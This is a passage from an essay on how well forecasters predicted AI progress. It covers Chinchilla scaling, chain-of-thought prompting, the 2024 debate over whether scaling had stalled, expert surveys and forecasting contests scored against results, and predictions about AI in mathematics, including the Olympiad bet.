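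The compute for a training run is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to learn from less text. OpenAI's scaling paper of 2020 had recommended spending most of any increase on size. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to check. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, lists the three methods they used: varying the amount of text for models of fixed size, varying the size for fixed amounts of compute, and fitting a formula to all the results. All three implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should make the model ten times larger and give it ten times as much text.

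The fitted formula, in nats per token, was

loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 / *D*⁰·²⁸

The first number is the randomness that no model can remove. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third the cost of having too little text. DeepMind's Gopher, finished in 2020, and a new model called Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
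|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Five-sixths of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, scored 67.5% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the constants in Chinchilla's scaling formula were somewhat off, but their corrected version also supported increasing model size and training data together.

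Gopher was one of the models that had shown weak gains in reasoning, so part of the evidence that larger models would stop improving came from a model that was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Companies had followed the advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) for two years.

Two readers quickly saw what followed from this. Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that PaLM would remain the largest model that uses every parameter for every token, because developers would now spend their compute on data. This held for at least the next two years among models of disclosed size. nostalgebraist pointed out in July 2022 that text was now the scarce resource and that nobody seemed to know how much good text there was. This was a more specific reason to expect trouble than Marcus had given, and it became the sceptics' main argument in 2024.

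### Chain of thought

The other development was a way of prompting existing models. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model did better at arithmetic if they had a character explain the solution step by step. They posted their examples on the forum 4chan, where few researchers saw them.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the same idea under the name chain-of-thought prompting. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives example questions with their answers, and Wei's team added the working. For a café that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the example includes the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before the answer. The model then writes out its own working for the next question. On a set of school word problems, this raised PaLM's score from 18% to 57%. The method gave little or no benefit in models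 much smaller than 100 billion parameters.

Writing out the steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, about two operations per parameter. GPT-3 therefore uses about 350 billion operations to produce the first token of an answer. If it writes 100 tokens of working first, it can use about a hundred times as many operations and draw on the intermediate results it has written.

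The result settled nostalgebraist's question by showing that prompts had been hiding large models' capacity for abstract reasoning, which nostalgebraist had expected in the same essay to amount to little. Gwern wrote in May 2022 that these "inner-monologue techniques" were producing striking gains and that there was more to come. Kokotajlo's story had included models that wrote notes to themselves, though he expected them to keep losing track of what they were doing in 2024 and to work properly only later.

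### "Scaling is over"

In November 2024 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Marcus said his prediction of diminishing returns had been confirmed. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, but Sam Altman wrote that "there is no wall". At the NeurIPS conference in December, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to supply training data.

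Sutskever's comments and The Information's report deserved more attention than most claims that scaling had reached its limits. Sutskever had expected gains from scale since AlexNet and had little reason to want them to stop. The report's sources had seen Orion's results, which outsiders could not see.

But OpenAI had already improved a model in another way. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI trained an existing pretrained model further, using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could grade, along with high-quality examples. Wei's team had shown a model how to write out its working, whereas o1 learned by trial and error which kinds of working led to correct answers. Its scores rose with the compute OpenAI used for this training and with the time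 the model spent on each question, so developers now had two more quantities to scale.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, a week after Sutskever's talk. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%. o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so the comparison was not quite equal, but the earlier models could hardly do the task.

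Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Fortune (2025) wrote that the launch only highlighted how OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the company described larger pretraining and more reasoning as two separate ways to improve a model. The scores that Willison collected show what each contributed:

| Model | How it differed | False answers on SimpleQA | Score on a coding benchmark |
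|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 61.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | Much larger pretraining | 37.1% | 45% |
| o3-mini | Smaller, with reasoning training | 80.3% | 60.4% |

Pretraining was clearly still working, because GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at both factual questions and programming. GPT-4.5 also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But o3-mini was better at programming, which customers were willing to pay for, and it was cheaper to run.

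Much better evidence appeared two years after the dispute, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for an unnamed newer model. These losses are averages of natural logarithms (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so they can be converted back into probabilities. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the newer model.

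Most of the improvement in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came late. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line that falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The people who said in 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining gains had slowed were therefore right, and the slowdown lasted another year, but any who meant that the method had reached its limit were wrong. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) plausibly explains the curve as OpenAI failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact, because the test set was small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between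 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alters the loss per token. But Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling paper and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a falling curve for Anthropic's models too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Anyone who concluded in 2024 that AI progress was ending was wrong. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In late 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the top scores on such an index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, so progress was speeding up while people argued over whether it had stopped. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of this depends on pretraining, and found that open-weight reasoning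 models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best models overall.

Sutskever read the slowdown more accurately than Marcus. He told Reuters that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever, which left room for progress by other methods. Marcus treated the slowdown of one method as the failure of the whole approach, although OpenAI had published a graph two months earlier showing that the next method worked.

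### Aaronson's admission

Few people who misjudged these developments explained why. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, did so in December 2023, after critics found his 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky. In it, he had said that his uncertainty about superhuman AI was "in the exponent", and that for all he knew it would take thousands of years.

Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, wrote that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Nobody understood why deep learning worked in enough detail to predict which abilities would appear at which size. Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from simply enlarging neural networks either. The few who did foresee it, such as Ray Kurzweil, made other predictions so precise that Aaronson doubted their method. Several experts agreed in the comments. Misha Belkin, who studies the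 theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress should be impossible with any foreseeable method. Ernest Davis, who had written about GPT-3 with Marcus, said he had not foreseen it even in 2019.

Aaronson is right that no established theory gave the answer in 2009. But that December, Shane Legg used a rough method to forecast human-level AI within three decades. Legg may have been lucky, and others had used similar reasoning to get dates that were far too early, but the method was good enough to make human-level AI in the next few decades a serious possibility.

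By his own account, Aaronson's mistake was to demand evidence from people who said that AI would change the world but not from people who said it wouldn't. His stated uncertainty did not justify that. Someone who has no idea whether a technology will take ten years or ten thousand, and who gives the same probability to each tenfold range in between, should see a one-third chance of it arriving within a century and a 10% chance within 20 years. Aaronson concluded that one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume that everything will stay about the same.

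He applied this to the next dispute as well. In 2023, many of his colleagues were confident that language models would soon stop improving as they ran out of training text. He wrote that he did not know whether they were right.

He also recalled thinking in 2014 that somebody should train a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but he supposed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. They did, since GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and nobody had yet invented the transformer. The idea was correct, but it would have failed for several more years.

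## Forecasting contests and surveys scored against results, 2016–2025

Aaronson and most of the others quoted so far chose to comment, and people tend to remember the commentators who were right. Surveys and contests partly avoid this problem because the organisers put the same questions to many people at about the same time and keep all the answers, including the bad ones. Since 2016, the organisers of several surveys and contests have asked how fast AI would improve, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to score the forecasts.

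### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied. It listed 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school essay, and each respondent estimated when a few of them would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the richest laboratories could reach it within a year if it tried.

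Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and that the researchers had expected about nine by then. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted 11 by June 2023. Their lists differ only on the essay-writing milestone. By Alexander's count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of the analysis. Their general sense of the pace was about right, since their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and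 a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had shortened their timelines by the same factor.

The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave each of the 32 milestones the same 28% chance, and so also expected nine to be reached, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics.

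### How wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have an even chance of being feasible, and others for its chance of being feasible within a fixed number of years. The two questions were equivalent, but the answers often disagreed. For example, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song typically said in ten years, while those asked for the chance that it would do so within ten years typically said 27.5%.

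The survey's most celebrated success was predicting that AI would be able to write high-school essays in 2023, but that date comes only from respondents who had to name a year. Alexander was amazed by the prediction because 2023 was exactly when he thought AI managed such essays. The published paper combined both wordings of the question and gave 2026.

| Milestone | Date from those who named a year | Date from both wordings | When it happened, according to Alexander |
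|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |

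(Angry Birds may not be a real miss. The question was whether a rich laboratory could do it, and none had much reason to try.)

Wording had a far larger effect on the question of human-level AI. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated the same for every occupation, and their forecast gave an even chance within 122 years. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to reach the task milestone in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

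Alexander suspected that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer. This can't be true of everyone, since 39% said in the survey that they had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". But the answers to two versions of the same question differed by 77 years, which is a good reason not to treat either number as the field's considered opinion.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

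Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. This time 740 researchers replied, only 45 of whom had taken part before. By June 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than this group expected and none that had come later. The comparison is slightly unfair because the group gave no date earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

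Other evidence against the 2022 group is harder to dismiss. Three of the nine milestones had already been reached by the time of the survey. For example, the researchers expected AI to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. But that would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

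Alexander suggests that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a problem's difficulty, and give about the same delay whenever they are asked. If they always did this, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys, but the typical date moved only three years later. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 did well partly because their usual answer for a problem of medium difficulty, five to ten years, happened to be about right for the years that followed.

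After ChatGPT, researchers expected human-level AI sooner. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The date by which machines had an even chance of outdoing people at every task was 2047, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Expected dates for 32 specific milestones came forward by an average of just one year. Question wording affected the forecasts for human-level AI more than the year between surveys did. Respondents who named a year put it 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away.

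The researchers surveyed in 2023 also estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. They thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms the least. At least in hindsight, they attributed much of the progress to computing, the cause that the AlexNet paper had named in 2012.

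### What language researchers believed about scaling

The researchers closest to language models were more sceptical than their colleagues realised. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences, about 5% of those who qualified.

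One question was whether existing techniques, given all the compute and data that might become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would, the largest such error in the survey. Scaling had loud supporters and much publicity, so its critics may have felt outnumbered even though they were a large majority.

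Nobody can score this as a forecast, because the century is far from over and "any important problem" is such a demanding standard that a person could have disagreed and still expected larger models to improve enormously. In the same survey, 57% said that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

Two other answers are easier to compare with what followed. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory, and 51% thought they would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Language models have since become far more capable without either. 72% said the field was concentrating too much on scale, but this was partly a judgement about what researchers should study and could be right even if scaling worked.

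The sample was not representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard of the survey. These biases would have to be very large to turn 17% into a majority.

### Steinhardt's contest and the Minerva paper

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest with more precise questions. He offered $5,000 in prizes for each question on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

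The hardest benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, they expected 57.1% and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, where progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the system.

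Nearly all of the forecast error on the MATH benchmark came from one paper, which Google published on the forecasts' target date. It described Minerva, a version of PaLM. A day earlier, the best published score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Minerva combined several improvements to PaLM, which on its own solved about 9% of the problems. Google trained PaLM further on 26 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its working before each answer, which brought the score to about 34%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 50.3%. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer can be the most common even if the model reaches it in only 30 of 100 attempts.

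When the contest opened, nobody had published PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting or this kind of voting, so a forecaster could hardly have predicted that combination. But it was reasonable to allow for a similar advance, because only a few methods had been tried on MATH, and scores on a new benchmark can rise very quickly once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, one of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

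Part of the problem was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who took part, thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of highly rated forecasters who could enter any range. They had put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

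Steinhardt said that he too had underestimated progress. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecast for 2025 was as high as just over 50%, a level AI reached three years early. He guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, and recalled someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Those researchers recorded no predictions, so his guess cannot be checked.

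### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts, with his reasons, for scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023. Both results were well within the range he had thought likely. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile.

Steinhardt then ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with better records. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. Hypermind came last. It had done well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where its median in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt had called this too low at the time, because combining the best results of two existing models would have given 74.2%.

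The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and the tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023. The 2024 results were not yet known, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecast for 2024 in their place to compare the tournament's participants with the others, even though Metaculus was itself being ranked. The actual results later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters.

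Steinhardt's reasoning was good evidence of skill because he predicted the causes of progress as well as the scores. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because companies would build larger general models, and they did. For MATH he listed several likely improvements, most of which happened, but he forgot that new models would also train on more data. Some forecasters had inside knowledge, including one participant in both Hypermind and the tournament who declined to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public.

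Metaculus has a longer record. According to Alexander, its forecasts on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI beat a simple statistical rule, but by about 30% less than its forecasts on all subjects. On one question about when general AI would arrive, the expected date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it. PaLM got little public attention, but some users saw it as confirmation that larger models would keep improving. They were right to react to it, though OpenAI's graphs had already suggested the same thing in 2020.

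### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament in Steinhardt's ranking was much larger and ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

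Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
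| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the experts came closer on all four questions. If each figure is treated as one forecast, the experts' lead on the logarithmic score averages 1.5 bits per question, about what a forecaster would gain by giving the actual outcome nearly three times the probability that another forecaster did. The same rapid improvement in language models decided all four questions, however, so they are not four separate tests.

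The experts did better on AI and the superforecasters did better on other subjects, including climate technology, so the two groups were equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, which advanced quickly. The experts' better result on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in one's own subject.

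Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. The result is weak evidence about forecasts of fast-moving benchmarks. A rule that assumes no change would have done terribly on MATH, and when Steinhardt's contest began there was hardly any trend on MATH to extrapolate. Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

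The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median arrival date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts, although only nine of those experts specialised in AI. The groups' relative accuracy in forecasting results on the MATH benchmark does not settle that disagreement.

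### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, far earlier than the 2,778 researchers had forecast a year before.

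| Question | Latest figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using ordinary computer programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
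| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

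Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench partly because some did not extrapolate the existing trend, and partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Many had looked for models inventing entirely new threats, but OpenAI could also raise the rating if a model gave enough help to people with basic training, and it did so on that basis.

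The revenue forecast was the worst. The figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But this doesn't fully explain the error, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. Forecasters who gave 80% confidence ranges were overconfident about revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the result, but were roughly calibrated on the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% did.

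### Why forecasts improved after 2021

Later forecasters had more evidence. In September 2021, forecasters had only a few results on MATH, no well-known case of a language model suddenly mastering it, and no record of earlier forecasters failing. A year later, at least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress. By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen scores on several benchmarks rise from very low to nearly perfect within a year or two.

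Some of the 2025 questions were also easier to forecast. A system had already scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and many forecasters expected scores to level off at around 90%, so a sensible answer could not be wrong by much. By contrast, MATH scores in 2021 had more than 90 points left to gain. Revenue has no maximum, and even people who expected extremely fast progress guessed about half the true figure.

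Self-selection might also explain the accuracy of AI Digest's readers. The 2016 and 2023 surveys went to everyone who had published at certain conferences, whereas these readers were unusually interested in AI and had high expectations of it. If this optimism had made them accurate, the readers who expected human-level AI by 2030 should have forecast the benchmarks better than the rest, but they did slightly worse, by a margin small enough to be chance.

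This comparison is evidence against optimism as the cause, but not against interest in AI. Readers who expected human-level AI later had also chosen to follow the subject closely and answer a long survey about it. Metaculus users choose their questions too, and their forecasts of MMLU in 2023 were much better than those of Hypermind's forecasters, who took part to earn money. No one has put the same benchmark questions to a random sample of AI researchers in the same year, so the effect of self-selection remains unknown. There are also few forecasting exercises to compare. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses.

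Expert panels have continued to give distant dates for harder achievements. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders predicted when they warned that superintelligence was close.

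Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she published new predictions for the year, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative.

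## Predictions about AI and mathematics, 2019–2026

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but a few people had expected early success and had explained why.

### Szegedy's feedback loop

In 2019, Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning "in the next decade" (*A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*). He thought the best way to get there was to first build a system that was better than human mathematicians.

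His argument depends on proof assistants, such as Lean, in which people write proofs as code. The proof assistant rejects any wrong step, so a computer can attempt millions of proofs and learn from the successes. Suppose a model can prove a theorem in one attempt out of a thousand. If it makes 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and the proof assistant will identify that proof without anyone reading the failures. Training the model on that proof then makes similar theorems easier for it to prove.

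AlphaZero had learned Go in much the same way, but Szegedy gave several reasons mathematics would be harder. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength, whereas a theorem prover needs a supply of suitable problems. A failed proof also gives little indication of how close it came to succeeding. Nearly all existing mathematics was in ordinary language, and translating it by hand into a form computers could check was slow. The computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had taken more than 20 person-years.

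Szegedy therefore wanted computers to learn the translation themselves, which he called autoformalization. Better translation would supply more problems to practise on, and the resulting gains in reasoning would improve the translation by filling the gaps that human authors leave in their proofs. He warned that a system might mistranslate a hard theorem into something trivially true, prove that, and then train on its own mistake.

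In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the mathematician Michael Harris objected that Szegedy had not said which humans he meant, since hardly any mathematicians are as good as Fields Medal winners, who hold the most famous prize in mathematics. Harris also raised a colleague's question of whether a computer could have thought of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, let alone proved it. Harris's objection was fair, and his colleague's question concerned an ability that a proof checker cannot test.

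The translation step soon became more practical. In 2022, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, reported that ordinary language models could translate 25.3% of competition problems perfectly, which surprised the researchers. DeepMind later used automatic translation to produce practice problems for AlphaProof. In a 2024 Twitter post, Szegedy said he had moved his target date for a superhuman AI mathematician from 2029 to 2026.

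Szegedy was right that AI would advance unusually early in mathematics, and mostly right about why. He overestimated how much this progress would depend on formal proofs, because the language models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

### Tao's co-author

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted in June 2023 that by 2026 AI would be a "trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians "when used properly" (Tao 2023, *Embracing change and resetting expectations*).

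Tao based this on GPT-4, whose mathematics often looked expert but turned out to be nonsense when he read it line by line. He noticed, though, that even the nonsense tended to mention relevant concepts, and that an expert could sometimes turn it into a correct argument. The model was already a source of ideas, but it was unreliable. He expected models to become reliable once they were connected to proof checkers, internet search and algebra software.

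Tao named a year and a cause in his forecast, though the qualifier "used properly" left him some room for error. The forecast came true, and by late 2026 it looked cautious. He was less accurate about how soon AI would help solve the hardest problems.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

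Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. To count, the system had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, settled on his figure after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He thought the hardest problems would be very hard for machines and gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of those years. A silver or bronze medal would not have surprised him.

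They published the terms in early 2022, and several readers thought both men were too pessimistic. One reader said that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, and Christiano admitted he was uneasy about holding the more unusual view. On a play-money prediction market, one trader lowered the probability from 58% to 40%.

Another reader, who had helped judge a similar contest, pointed out that a gold medal might not require much insight. In 2015, a program that could work through routine algebra might have scored 35 points without being able to solve the hardest problem.

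In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, enough for silver and one point short of gold. Even a gold score would not have settled the bet, because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and the programs had taken up to three days on some of them. AlphaProof solved that year's hardest problem, but not within the time limit.

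A year later, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Both models scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, and failed on the hardest problem, much as the contest judge had described. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability Christiano had, so he gained log₂ (0.16 / 0.08), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂ (0.92 / 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means someone who trusted them equally before should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much weight. Christiano originally included this in the terms, but withdrew it when a reader objected that neither of them had studied the question closely.

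Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely. On the logarithmic score, his forecast gets −2.64 bits and Christiano's −3.64, while a 40% forecast gets −1.32. Christiano's mistake was common, since his 8% was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

The bet was also a poor test of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about, which was whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. The Olympiad result mainly showed that AI had improved faster than either expected. A gold medal in 2025, after a near miss in 2024, is consistent with the smooth trends Christiano predicted.

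### Whether the gold medal showed anything new

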